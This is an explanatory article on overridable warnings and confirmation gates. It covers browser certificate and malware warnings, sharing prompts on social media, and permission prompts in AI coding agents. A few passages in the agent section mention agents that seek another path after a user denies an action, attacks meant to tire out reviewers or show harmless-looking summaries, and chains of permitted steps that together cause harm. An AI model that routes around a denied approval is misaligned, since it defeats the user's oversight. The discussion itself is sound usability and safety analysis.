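# Warnings and confirmation prompts that users can override, in browsers, social media and AI assistants

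## How a warning that can be overridden changes what people do

A confirmation gate is a step in software that interrupts an action and lets it continue only after the person confirms. Going ahead despite the gate is an override. Confirmation gates include security warnings in web browsers, "are you sure?" dialogs, and the permission prompts of phone apps and AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or operating websites.

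Designers use overridable warnings and confirmation prompts when they want to caution people about an action without forbidding it. These may help people tell good choices from bad ones. They may also just add a little effort to every choice, or people may start clicking through them without reading.

### Between a block and silence

A warning that can be overridden, or gate, falls between a hard block, where the software refuses and offers no way past, and silent compliance, where it does what the person asked and shows nothing. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a field study of browser warnings, describes how browser makers choose between blocking and warning. If there is no doubt that an attack is happening, the browser shows an error page that the user cannot bypass. If the alarm might be false, it shows an interstitial, a full-page warning that appears before the requested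 page and lets the user continue. The designer of a gate therefore leaves the user to decide whether the threat is real, and the user may or may not be better able to judge.

In October 2026, Google's Chrome browser began warning all users before it opens a public website over HTTP, the older web protocol that does not encrypt traffic. Chrome shows a box saying that the site does not support a secure connection and that attackers could view or change the information sent. Users can then choose "Continue to site" or "Return". Chrome previously marked such pages with a "Not Secure" label in the address bar. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, point out that users can miss a label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. The new warning appears before their data is exposed. To keep the warnings rare, Chrome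 does not repeatedly warn users about an insecure site they visit regularly, and in a trial the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, according to Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*. Users can also turn the warnings off.

In May 2020, Twitter required users to confirm that they wanted to view certain posts by Donald Trump that glorified violence (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, 2023). The posts stayed up, and anyone could read them with one click.

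In its original default setting, for example, the AI programming agent Claude Code shows a prompt asking the user to allow each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this "means a lot of clicking" and that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on most of its plans instead, but users can still choose the prompts.

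All of these designs add friction, meaning time, clicks or effort that a design adds to an action without forbidding it.

### Information, pause, cost and disapproval

An overridable warning or prompt can change behaviour by informing people, making them pause, requiring extra effort, or signalling that somebody disapproves. Most do several of these at once. Even a bare "Are you sure?" takes a click and a second, and suggests the right answer might be no. The distinctions matter because these mechanisms affect good and bad actions differently.

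If a warning works by *information*, people learn something from it about the particular action they are about to take, for instance that the post they are about to share is false. Bad actions should then fall while good ones stay about the same. The effect should largely vanish if the message is replaced with an empty box, or if people already knew what it says. People should also report different beliefs about the post after seeing the warning. When the same generic message, such as "this may be dangerous", appears for good and bad actions alike, people can only tell them apart using what they already know.

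A warning that works by making people *pause* gives them time to use what they already know, but teaches them nothing new. If this is how a warning works, an empty box with a short delay should do nearly as well as a box with text, people's beliefs should not change, and the gain should come mostly from decisions they would otherwise have rushed. The benefit is limited, because three extra seconds will not teach someone to tell a safe command from a dangerous one.

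Warnings can also change behavior by adding effort. An extra click takes the same effort whether a post is true or false, so it should reduce sharing of both, especially of posts that people only half wanted to share. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European elections and found that each additional click required for sharing substantially reduced it. Every statement in the experiment was false, so it could not test whether extra clicks would reduce sharing of true statements as much. Extra clicks also do not always deter people. Akhawe and Felt saw no such effect in browser malware warnings, and they suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and then click as often as they must.

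A warning works through *disapproval* when it shows people that the platform objects to what they are about to do, or reminds them that their followers might. The effect should be larger for public actions than for private ones, and larger when people care about the opinion of whoever disapproves. If the disapproval applies only to bad actions, good ones may become more common because doing them now looks better. If it applies to the whole activity, both good and bad actions should fall, and the result will look the same as if the effort of getting past the warning had put people off.

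Guriev and colleagues built a formal model of sharing on Twitter around a similar division. A policy can make people update their beliefs about a post, make them think more about their own reputation, or make sharing harder. The second effect is the closest to disapproval. The first two can both reduce sharing of false posts without reducing sharing of true ones, so share counts alone would not distinguish them. The researchers therefore also measured belief directly, by asking participants how likely each post was to be true. The model does not treat a pause as a separate effect. The researchers note that even an extra click, besides making sharing harder, interrupts people long enough to think of their reputation.

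Repetition should weaken some of a warning's effects more than others. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus as it is repeated. A person who no longer reads a prompt gets no information from it and does not really pause, but still has to click. A prompt that people see too often should therefore come closer to adding only the effort of a click, which is its least useful effect.

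### Why the click-through rate is not enough

The usual measure of a warning that can be overridden is its click-through rate, the share of warnings shown that people override. The share they heed is called adherence. Companies can count both automatically, which is probably why so much of the evidence consists of these rates.

Clicking through a warning can mean opposite things. Akhawe and Felt write that a user who does so has either ignored the warning, because they didn't read or understand it, or made an informed decision that it is a false alarm or that their computer is safe against the attack. Leaving the page is also ambiguous, since the user may have understood the danger or may not have cared enough about the page to continue.

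Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, report on a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, who explained why they heeded or overrode a real warning at the time they saw it. They gave many reasons, which varied with context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who work with AI agents described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than trust.

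There is a further difficulty, which is that people disagree about what the rate *should* be. It arises over false alarms, warnings shown when nothing is wrong. When a browser cannot verify a website's certificate, the file that vouches for the site's identity, an attacker may be sitting between the user and the site. Or the site's owner may have set up the server badly. The browser usually cannot tell which. Akhawe and Felt set out two competing views of what the warning ought to do in the harmless case:

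- It should stop everyone. If visitors turn away even from harmless misconfigured sites, the owners have a reason to get valid certificates. The ideal click-through rate for false alarms is 0%.
- It should help people recognise false alarms and dismiss them correctly. The ideal click-through rate for false alarms is 100%.

So if users override most false alarms, the warning's designer has either failed badly or nearly succeeded, depending on the view. Akhawe and Felt want users to override none of the certificate warnings they see, and browsers to show as few false alarms as possible. That aim is sensible, but it does not settle what users should do about the false alarms that remain.

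A policy of stopping every user can make sense because its main benefit is getting a third party to fix the fault, which click counts don't measure. Google's HTTP warning partly follows this approach. Thompson and colleagues had contacted the companies responsible for the most insecure traffic and expected them to move to encryption before the warning became the default. But the policy works only if a third party can fix the fault. In a coding agent, most prompts concern routine commands, so a user who turned them all down would have an agent that did nothing.

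The click-through rate works as a measure when false alarms are rare. In 2013, nearly all browser warnings about known malware and phishing sites (sites that trick people into giving up passwords) were correct, so the ideal rate was close to 0%. False alarms are more common with most other warnings and prompts that users can override.

### Discrimination

A better measure is discrimination, which is the share of bad actions that a gate stops minus the share of good actions that it stops. A gate scores 100 percentage points if it stops every bad action and no good ones, zero if it stops both equally often, and minus 100 if it stops every good action and no bad ones. Medical statisticians use the same subtraction to grade diagnostic tests. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) similarly recommends that studies measure how well people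 distinguish true content from false.

Two users can have the same click-through rate but differ greatly in discrimination. For example, an AI agent might show each of them 1,000 permission prompts, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 harmless. One user reads the prompts but makes some mistakes, denying 60% of the dangerous ones and 6% of the harmless ones. The other pays no attention and denies prompts at random, at the same overall rate. The table gives the expected numbers for both, with two extreme users for comparison.

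| User | Dangerous prompts denied (of 10) | Harmless prompts denied (of 990) | Prompts approved | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the prompts | 6 | 59.4 | 93.5% | 54 points |
| Denies at random | 0.65 | 64.7 | 93.5% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Denies everything | 10 | 990 | 0% | 0 |

The reader and the random denier have the same click-through rate. One stops six dangers and the other stops fewer than one.

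The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous prompts that the user denies, and *h* the share of harmless prompts that the user denies. Then

click-through rate = 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*h*

discrimination = *d* − *h*

When *p* is 1%, moving *d* from zero to one changes the click-through rate by only one percentage point, so the rate depends almost entirely on *h*, the treatment of harmless prompts. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous. A user who denied all ten dangerous prompts and 55 harmless ones would approve 93.5% of the prompts, and so would a user who denied 65 harmless prompts and approved all ten dangerous ones.

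Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this high rate as a sign that many of them click reflexively. They may well do so, but if one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a user who judged every prompt correctly would still approve 99%. Without other evidence, the approval rate can't show whether users are judging the prompts well or not at all.

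That evidence is harder to get because researchers have to know which actions were bad. Akhawe and Felt could not identify the false alarms among their certificate warnings. Experimenters can solve this by planting the dangers or by using posts that fact-checkers have already judged. A comparison group that sees no gate also helps, because some people would have changed their minds anyway. The comparison can also show that a gate increases good actions, which makes the share of good actions stopped negative and raises discrimination.

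Discrimination is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't reflect how common dangers are or how much harm they do. The reader in the example denies about ten harmless actions for every dangerous one. That is worthwhile if the dangerous action would delete a customer database and each needless denial wastes half a minute, but not if it would only overwrite a scratch file. In both cases, the reader also spends time reading a thousand prompts.

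### Whose action the gate interrupts

Chrome's HTTP warning and a prompt before sharing a post both give users a chance to reconsider their own decision, whereas a permission prompt in a coding agent lets them decide whether the agent may act. For example, if a user tells the agent to fix a bug and it proposes deleting a folder along the way, the user has to authorise or refuse the deletion.

A warning about a user's own choice raises the question of paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, because someone else has judged that the choice may be a mistake and made it harder to carry out. A prompt before sharing complicates the charge, since it is partly for the benefit of other readers. A prompt that asks the user to approve an AI agent's action is mainly a check on the agent. It gives the user more say over the work and doesn't second-guess their judgment. Users also have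 little reason to feel disapproved of, since the agent proposed the action.

Approval prompts for AI agents are difficult because of the judgement they require. People who click on a link know what they want from the page. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) emphasises that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the system at the same time, which includes foreseeing what each step might lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that agent approval inherits the old problems of security warnings and adds a new one, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and, an hour later, ask to post a summary to a web page. Each step looks fine on its own, but the two together cause harm, and the second prompt shows only the request to post.

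A user who turns back at a browser warning does not visit the site, but denying an AI agent's request may not end the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. A count of denied prompts can therefore overstate how many dangers the prompts prevented. Attackers may also exploit the prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks built to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

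Some designs let users do more than approve or reject an action. According to the *Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for a simple confirmation or return control to the user, who can change the details before anything runs. The second option at least gives a user who partly agrees an alternative to clicking yes.

In the same conversation, an AI assistant can ask users to confirm their own decisions and to check the assistant's. If a user tells it to delete ten years of email and it replies "Are you sure?", the user gets a chance to reconsider their own decision, even though the assistant will do the deleting. If the user asked only for a tidier inbox and the assistant proposes the deletion, the same question lets the user check the assistant's judgment.

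## Browser security warnings in 25 million real encounters

Researchers have studied the certificate warning more than any other browser warning. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it checks that the computer at the other end belongs to the site the user asked for. The site presents a certificate, and the browser checks that an organisation it trusts issued the certificate, that the name on it matches the site's address, and that it has not expired. If any check fails, the browser shows a warning, whether the cause is an attacker or a site owner who forgot to renew the certificate.

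In 2013 Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to browser security warnings in ordinary browsing. Most people heeded most kinds of warning, but a much smaller share heeded the most common one. For several years before that, laboratory studies had led many security experts to think that users dismissed such warnings without a thought.

### What happened in the laboratory

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 university students and staff to pick out the fakes among 20 websites. The last site triggered a certificate warning, and 15 of the 22 (68%) immediately clicked "OK" without reading it. The researchers then asked participants what they had just accepted or declined. Only one could explain it, 18 did not know, and three were wrong, including one who thought the warning was about cookies.

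The participants had come to look for fraud, so they should have been more careful than usual. But they were using the researchers' laptop, the dialog selected acceptance by default, and opening the site was part of the exercise. It is hard to know in which direction these conditions skewed the result.

In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information on their bank's website and on a university library's. According to Akhawe and Felt's review of the early research, 90% of people clicked through the certificate warnings on the bank's site in both Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% clicked through the newer warning in Firefox 3. On the library's site, the rates were 95% in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3, so people were only slightly more careful on the bank's site. In a separate online survey of 409 people by the same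 team, fewer than half said they would continue past such a warning.

Phishing warnings did better. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You’ve Been Warned*, recruited 60 people for what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants bought small items from Amazon and eBay with their own cards. After each purchase the researchers sent them a fake email from the shop, with a link to a fake login page, and all but two people followed at least one link. What happened next depended on the browser:

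- None of the 20 Firefox users, whose browser interrupted them with a warning, gave their details to the fake site.
- Nine of the 20 people who saw a full-page warning in Internet Explorer did.
- Internet Explorer also had a weaker warning, a small box that offered no choice and did not stop the page. Nine of the ten people in this group gave their details, the same number as in a group of ten who saw no warning at all.

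The small warning box could take five seconds to appear, and people who were already typing dismissed it by accident. Of the people who saw one of the two interrupting warnings, 79% heeded it. The study is therefore evidence against warnings that do not interrupt, though experts often counted it as evidence against warnings in general.

Internet Explorer's full-page warning seems to have been less effective because it resembled the browser's page for certificate problems. Half the people who saw it said they recognised it, compared with a fifth of the Firefox users, and one explained, "Oh, I always ignore those". Egelman and colleagues think people mistook a serious warning for a routine one. However, the participants were using the browser they already preferred, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

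The main challenge to the laboratory rates came from Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, who repeated Sunshine's experiment in 2011 with a more representative group of people. Click-through rates on the bank's site were again high, at 80% in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. But more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The researchers concluded that the setting had inflated both their own rates and Sunshine's.

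A 2007 experiment suggests how much people's response to a warning could depend on whether they have something to lose. Schechter and colleagues had 57 people log in to a bank's website, some with their own passwords and some with invented ones, which put nothing of theirs at risk. Overall, 53% clicked through a certificate warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

### Counting warnings in Chrome and Firefox

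Akhawe and Felt used the statistics that Chrome and Firefox send to Google and Mozilla when users agree to share them. They added counters that recorded each time a warning appeared and whether the user continued to the page or left. The counters covered only warnings that users could override, and recorded an override only if the user completed every step. The data included the browser version and operating system, but no other information about the user or the site.

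Over about ten weeks in the spring and early summer of 2013, they recorded 25,405,944 malware, phishing and certificate warnings.

| Warning | Browser | Warnings counted | Click-through rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | Firefox | 2,163,866 | 7.2% |
| Malware | Chrome | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Firefox | 100,004 | 9.1% |
| Phishing | Chrome | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| Certificate | Firefox | 10,976 | 33.0% |
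| Certificate | Chrome | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

In five of the six rows, most people turned back, which is a much better record than the laboratory studies would suggest. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so turning back from those was almost always right.

However, Chrome's certificate warning made up two thirds of the warnings in the sample. Multiplying each warning's override rate by the number of times it appeared gives about 13 million overrides, slightly more than half of the total. Users therefore overrode most of the warnings they saw, even though they heeded most types of warning. The rates for individual types are more useful to designers who want to know whether a particular warning can work, while the overall rate is closer to an ordinary Chrome user's daily experience.

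The figure for Firefox's certificate warning is the least reliable in the table. It comes from 10,976 warnings shown to people testing a pre-release version of the browser. The original counter mixed full-page warnings with ones inside small embedded frames, which users might never notice, and produced a rate of only 4.3%. The paper also reports the corrected rate inconsistently, with values between 31.6% and 33.0%. The comparison with Chrome still holds, because Chrome's pre-release users had a much higher rate of 73.3%.

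Everyone in the sample had agreed to share data or, in some test versions, had not opted out. Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people care less about privacy and click through dialogs more readily, which would make the true clickthrough rates lower than the measured ones, but they had no way to check.

Technical skill did not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users overrode 31.0% of Chrome's phishing warnings, compared with 17.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no protection against a fake login page. The Linux figure is based on only 577 warnings, however, and Linux users overrode Chrome's malware warning least often. Egelman and colleagues had also noticed that Internet Explorer users with more technical experience tended to ignore the warnings more.

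These percentages describe the warnings of 2013. Google was already changing Chrome's by early 2014.

### Did extra clicks deter anyone?

Chrome users overrode malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks to proceed and Firefox required only one. Chrome hid the link for proceeding behind another marked "Advanced", and its designers expected this extra step to be a strong deterrent.

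Overriding a certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox: "I Understand The Risks", then "Add Exception", then "Confirm Security Exception" in a second dialog. Of the people who made the first two clicks, 84% made the third. This fits Akhawe and Felt's suggestion that people make a single decision.

This evidence is weak partly because the 84% covers only the last step, by which time the least determined users had probably left. The researchers had no data on how many gave up between the first click and the second. Comparing two browsers also cannot isolate the effect of a click, because the warnings differed in other ways. Chrome's malware warning might have been even less effective with one click. The data do show that an extra click does not reliably make a warning effective.

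A later survey, reported in *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014), suggests the opposite. It showed people recruited online screenshots of a Chrome malware warning on YouTube. 37% said they would proceed when the first screen gave them that option, compared with 15% when they had to choose "Advanced" first. The researchers thought the extra step was the most likely reason, although the "Advanced" version also offered more information and choices.

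The two results may be compatible. People answering a survey had no video to watch, so they had little reason to persist, whereas people who meet a warning in ordinary browsing usually want to see the page. An extra click probably deters people who only half want something, as in the French Facebook experiment on sharing, but has little effect on those who have made up their minds. If so, it offers little protection when a user is keen to do something dangerous.

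### Why Chrome's certificate rate was twice Firefox's

The gap between the two certificate warnings was 37 percentage points. The number of clicks could account for some of it, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the clicks were the cause and considered four other explanations.

Firefox's warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in the title. The researchers thought this probably helped, but the two browsers' malware and phishing warnings also looked different, and users' override rates for those differed much less. They argued that Chrome attracting people who take more risks could explain only a few percentage points of the gap, because such people would override malware warnings too.

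Chrome also came with a list of important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, on which users could not override a certificate error. These hard blocks made up 20% of all Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox, and the researchers left them out of the click-through rate. Firefox's rate therefore included more warnings on sites where people had a lot to lose and might well have turned back. This explains at most 15 of the 37 points, because that figure assumes nobody would have overridden the errors that Chrome blocked, and some people surely would have.

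One explanation for Chrome's higher override rate is that it repeated warnings that Firefox showed only once. After a user overrode a warning, Firefox by default stored an exception and did not warn again about the same certificate on that site, while Chrome warned on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who meets two sites with certificate errors, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. In Firefox, the user sees two warnings and overrides one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the user sees ten and overrides nine, a rate of 90%, despite making the same decisions and running the same risks.

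The researchers did not measure how often people returned to sites with faulty certificates, but a rough calculation shows that a few return visits could explain the gap between the two browsers. Suppose Chrome users, like Firefox users, overrode a third of the warnings on sites they were visiting for the first time, and never returned to the rest. If they visited each site they had accepted about five times, their click-through rate would be roughly 70%, which would account for the whole gap. Chrome's certificate warnings do seem to have recurred often, since the browsers that showed any showed an average of 3.7 each in about five weeks.

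This is a serious problem when comparing designs by click-through rate. A warning that doesn't save the user's answer will look worse than one that does, even if people make equally good decisions about both. It may also become less effective, because people who keep answering the same question have less reason to read it.

In a follow-up experiment summarised by Almuhimedi and colleagues, researchers put a copy of Firefox's certificate warning into Chrome. Fewer people clicked through the copy than through Chrome's own warning, so something about the warning itself mattered, though the researchers found that it was not the imagery, the styling or the number of clicks. But more people clicked through the copy than through the original in Firefox, so part of the gap between Chrome and Firefox came from their users or from something else about the browsers, possibly remembered exceptions.

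### A decision in a second and a half

Akhawe and Felt also timed how long Chrome users spent on certificate warnings. Of those who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, barely long enough to read a sentence. People who turned back took longer, but 47% of them still left within 3.5 seconds.

Chrome's warning named the particular fault it had found, and people responded differently to different faults.

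| Fault in the certificate | Share of warnings | Click-through rate | Users clicked through about half within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name does not match | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Users dismissed warnings about the most common fault fastest and most often. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, or habituation. They also take the 24-point difference between the top and bottom rows as evidence that at least some people notice what the warning is about.

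A less gloomy explanation for the speed is that people recognise the most common fault, an untrusted issuer, and they may often be right to dismiss the warning. This fault is typically permanent. Some sites, for example, sign their own certificates, so a regular visitor would have met the same warning in Chrome on every visit. That person can dismiss it in a second because they decided weeks ago to trust the site. An expired certificate is more of a surprise, since the site worked properly until recently.

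Akhawe and Felt considered a related possibility, that untrusted issuers turn up mostly on unimportant sites, where people care less. They rejected it because the type of fault made little difference in Firefox, where between 80% and 88% of people confirmed the exception for each common combination of faults. This argument is not very convincing, because Firefox recorded the fault only after people had clicked "Add Exception". If people decide only once, as the researchers suggest, those who clicked had already decided. The fault could have affected who reached the dialog without affecting what they did there.

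So the timings fit both fatigue and quick recognition, and distinguishing between the two requires experiments that control how often each person sees a warning. In either case, most people learned little from the warning text.

Users also rarely opened the extra information that warnings offered. People clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. In Firefox, nobody in the sample opened "Technical Details", and only 3% of those who reached the second dialog chose to view the certificate. If designers put a fact that users need for their decision behind a link, almost none of them will see it.

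A minority took some care. People backed out of Firefox's second dialog 14.6% of the time. They unticked the box that would have stored the exception permanently 21.3% of the time, which the researchers take to mean that many of those who went ahead were still wary of the site.

### Warnings about familiar sites

Malware warnings are almost always right, but some users override them. Almuhimedi and colleagues suspected that people trusted familiar sites more than they trusted the browser. They analysed 3,875,758 Chrome malware warnings from four weeks in early 2014, and had the browser check whether each site was in the user's history. Users overrode 25.4% of the warnings about sites they had visited before, and 13.1% of the warnings about new ones.

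People may want familiar sites more, so the field data do not prove that trust was the reason. The survey gives more direct evidence. In the versions that offered a simple choice, 31% to 38% of participants said they would continue to YouTube, but only 3% to 8% to an unknown blog. Across all versions, 34% thought the most likely result of continuing to YouTube was an infected computer, compared with 77% for the blog. Many wrote that a site like YouTube would not carry malware, so the warning must be a mistake.

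Years of safe visits to a site are good evidence that its owners are honest, but poor evidence about whether attackers have recently broken into it or placed malicious advertisements on it. Chrome's warning already explained that a site the user had visited safely before could now infect their computer. The researchers could not tell whether people had missed that sentence or read it and not believed it. They recommended a separate warning for well-known sites, saying that the site is usually safe but that attackers have temporarily compromised it.

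People's behaviour was also less predictable when they had visited a site before. The daily click-through rate ranged from 15.6% to 54.3% for previously visited sites, compared with 9.3% to 17.2% for new ones. The researchers had expected the overall rate to rise on days when more of the blocked sites were familiar, but it did not, so something else was causing it to vary.

News coverage may be one reason override rates vary. On 4 February 2013, a problem at an advertising network set off malware warnings on several major news sites, and Chrome showed more than ten times the usual number of warnings. The network called them a false alarm, news outlets repeated this, and users overrode 15% of them. Five days later, a similar incident affected YouTube and ABC News. This time the coverage urged people to heed the warnings, and the override rate fell to 8%. Two incidents are weak evidence, as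 the researchers acknowledge, but several survey participants said they would search the news or social media before deciding whether to proceed.

Some participants had also confused the malware warning with the certificate warning. One wrote that they trusted YouTube and that "sometimes the internet browser doesn't have the right certificate". Internet Explorer users had made much the same mistake in the 2008 laboratory study. Both of Chrome's warnings were mainly red, and people who had learned that the certificate warning was often a false alarm assumed the same of the malware warning. A warning's credibility can therefore depend on the accuracy of any other warning that looks like it. Google changed the background of the certificate warning to yellow-orange so that users could tell the two apart.

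Google could have reduced the click-through rate for malware warnings to zero by removing the option to proceed. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that it kept the option because a determined user might turn off the protection for every site, or open the page in a browser that did not block it. One survey participant, shown the warning about YouTube, planned to close the tab and try the address in Firefox.

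## Chrome's redesigned certificate warning

In 2013 Chrome users clicked through about 70% of certificate warnings, roughly twice the rate in Firefox, and Google set out to lower that rate. Over the next three years its researchers tried new pictures, wording and buttons, and had Chrome remember users' earlier answers for longer. The new buttons and the longer storage greatly affected the rate, while the pictures and wording had almost no effect.

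### Six experimental warnings

The first attempt ran for ten days in August 2013. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly showed a small share of Chrome users either one of six experimental warnings or the ordinary one, and counted the responses to 130,754 warnings (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*, 2014). SSL is an older name for the encryption that HTTPS sites use. Three of the experimental warnings added a picture to Chrome's own design. Of the other three, one copied Firefox's warning, one copied it without its human figure, and one adapted it to Google's house style.

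| Warning | Click-through rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chrome's ordinary warning | 67.9% |
| Chrome's, with a policeman | 68.9% |
| Chrome's, with a criminal | 66.5% |
| Chrome's, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's | 56.1% |
| Copy of Firefox's, no picture | 55.9% |
| Copy of Firefox's, Google styling | 55.8% |

The researchers used the pictures to test a finding from psychology that people behave more responsibly near images of watching eyes. The policeman and the criminal both stared at the user, while the traffic light conveyed "stop" without a face. Only the criminal lowered the rate, by 1.4 points, and the researchers suspect that the picture frightened a few people. Google's styling made no real difference, although they had expected a warning that looked like an ordinary company product to be easier to ignore.

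The Firefox copies took two clicks to override, because the button for continuing appeared only after the user clicked "I Understand the Risks". Of the people who made the first click, 98% made the second. The researchers concluded that such a simple extra step deters hardly anyone. But the 98%, like the figure for Firefox's last click, leaves out people who had already given up. All three copies had the extra step, so there was no one-click copy to compare them with. The hidden button may have caused some of the 12-point gap between Chrome's design and Firefox's, though the researchers attributed the gap to Firefox's text, layout or default button.

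### What people understood

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then designed a new warning, described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted people to understand the warning so that they could make an informed decision. If that failed, they wanted people to at least follow its advice.

They divided comprehension into three things that a user would need to know:

- The source of the threat. The suspected attacker is somewhere on the network between the user and the site. A sensible user would therefore ask whether they trust the airport's Wi-Fi, and not whether the site's owners are honest.
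- The data at risk. An attacker could see or change the user's data on that one site, including data already stored there, but not the files on the user's computer.
- The chance of a false alarm. Banks and big email providers rarely set up their servers badly, so a warning on one of their sites is more likely to mean a real attack.

Chrome's old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and had a paragraph about operating systems and security credentials. The researchers replaced this with "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. By a standard readability formula, the old text required eleven years of schooling and the new text between six and seven. They moved the technical explanation behind a link marked "Advanced".

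To test the wording, the researchers collected 7,537 answers from American internet users, who had to answer a question before they could read a web page. Each respondent saw the text of one of five warnings, all in the same plain layout.

The researchers asked people whether ignoring the warning while checking their email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their email. The second answer was correct. They also asked what a hacker might see if people ignored the warning on Facebook or on Bank of America's site. The choices were friends' photos, films they had watched, bank statements, documents on their computer, or all of these. The correct answers were photos for Facebook and statements for the bank. The table gives the share who answered each question correctly.

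| Warning text | Source of the threat | Data at risk, Facebook | Data at risk, Bank of America |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Chrome text | 49.2% | 12% | 18% |
| Old Chrome text | 37.7% | 14% | 18% |
| Firefox | 39.3% | 11% | 20% |
| Internet Explorer | 39.3% | 10% | 19% |
| Safari | 35.9% | 13% | 14% |

Guessing would get the first question right half the time. Readers of the four older texts did worse than that, so those texts seem to have led people towards the wrong answer. Readers of the new text did only as well as guessing, so it may have avoided misleading people without teaching them much.

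On the second question, most people chose "all of the above" for both sites, and the wording made no significant difference. Overestimating the danger might make people more careful, but it doesn't help them choose well, because someone who thinks every override exposes their whole computer has no reason to treat a bank's site differently from a site that holds nothing private.

The third question tested whether people could judge false alarms. Some respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a hacker was to see their bank balance if they ignored the warning while paying bills. Others rated the chance that a hacker could see which films they had watched. Ratings were higher for the bank with every version of the text, which the researchers took as a hopeful sign. This is weak evidence, though, because people who knew nothing about badly configured servers might give the same answers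 just from knowing that thieves care more about bank balances than films.

### Opinionated design

The researchers had more success with what they call opinionated design, the use of visual cues to promote one option over another. They wanted even users who read nothing to see which choice the browser recommended. They made the button for returning to safety bright blue, the style Google uses for the main action on its other pages. The option to continue was a dark grey text link that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". In the old warning, the two choices had looked equally prominent.

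A field experiment in June and July 2014 separated the new wording from the new look. It used pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group:

- With the old text and the old design, people heeded 30.9% of warnings.
- With the new text in the old design, they heeded 32.1%.
- With both the new text and the new design, they heeded 58.3%.

The new wording therefore added about one percentage point, and the new design added another 26. A fourth version, with a yellow background instead of grey, reached only 53.3%. The researchers had favoured yellow because it would show that the warning was less serious than the red ones for malware and phishing, but they dropped it.

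Felt and colleagues changed the buttons' colours and hid the link at the same time, so we cannot tell from the experiment which mattered more. They cite earlier findings that adding a step like this improves adherence by 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated the step is. If those figures apply here, the look of the buttons probably accounted for much of the improvement in adherence.

Google released the grey version to everyone in Chrome 37 in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% in the first month of the new one. It was still 61% around the new year, which the researchers took as a sign that the improvement was not just due to novelty. However, most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so many had seen the new design only a few times by then.

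### Did the new warning inform people?

Adherence rose by 25 percentage points, but most of the additional people who turned back were probably avoiding harmless sites. The researchers could not tell real attacks from false alarms, so they did not know whether people had become any better at distinguishing them.

Suppose one warning in a hundred came from a real attack. If the redesign didn't change how people responded to real attacks, the share of false alarms they heeded must have risen by about 25 percentage points to produce the overall increase. If it persuaded everyone to heed warnings about real attacks, that share must still have risen by at least 24 points. The overall increase is consistent with people becoming either better or worse at telling real attacks from false alarms.

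The blue button could persuade people to be more careful in general without helping them judge the warning in front of them, because the advice was the same for an attack on a bank's site as for a hobbyist's expired certificate. The experiment supports this, since the text that slightly improved understanding hardly changed behaviour, while the design changed behaviour a great deal with the same text. The button was arguably still informative, because it showed that the browser's makers thought people should leave, and someone who knows nothing about network attacks may be wise to follow an expert's advice. But the design also steered people, and steering needs a different justification from informing, which is that wrongly abandoning a visit does little harm compared with a successful attack.

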